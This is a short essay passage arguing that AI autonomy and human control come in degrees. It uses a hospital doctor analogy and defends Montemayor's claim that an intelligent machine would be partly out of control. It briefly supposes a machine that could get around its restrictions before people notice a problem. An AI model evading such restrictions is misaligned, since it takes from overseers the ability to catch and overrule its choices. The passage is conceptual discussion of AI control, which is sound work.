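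Self-government and control both come in degrees. A hospital doctor decides which symptoms to investigate and which research questions to pursue. She is autonomous even though the hospital can limit the drugs she prescribes, review her decisions and suspend her. A machine could be in a similar position if it chose its own questions but needed human approval to use any tools beyond those its work required.

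This removes the strict choice between a tool and a machine that nobody can stop. A hospital could let an intelligent machine choose which unexplained fevers to study and still require a doctor's signature before it changed anyone's treatment. A trade-off remains, because wherever the machine is free to choose, people haven't determined the result. They can overrule it only if they notice the problem in time and the machine can't get around the restrictions. Montemayor's claim still holds in this weaker form, since he says only that an intelligent machine would be out of control to some extent.
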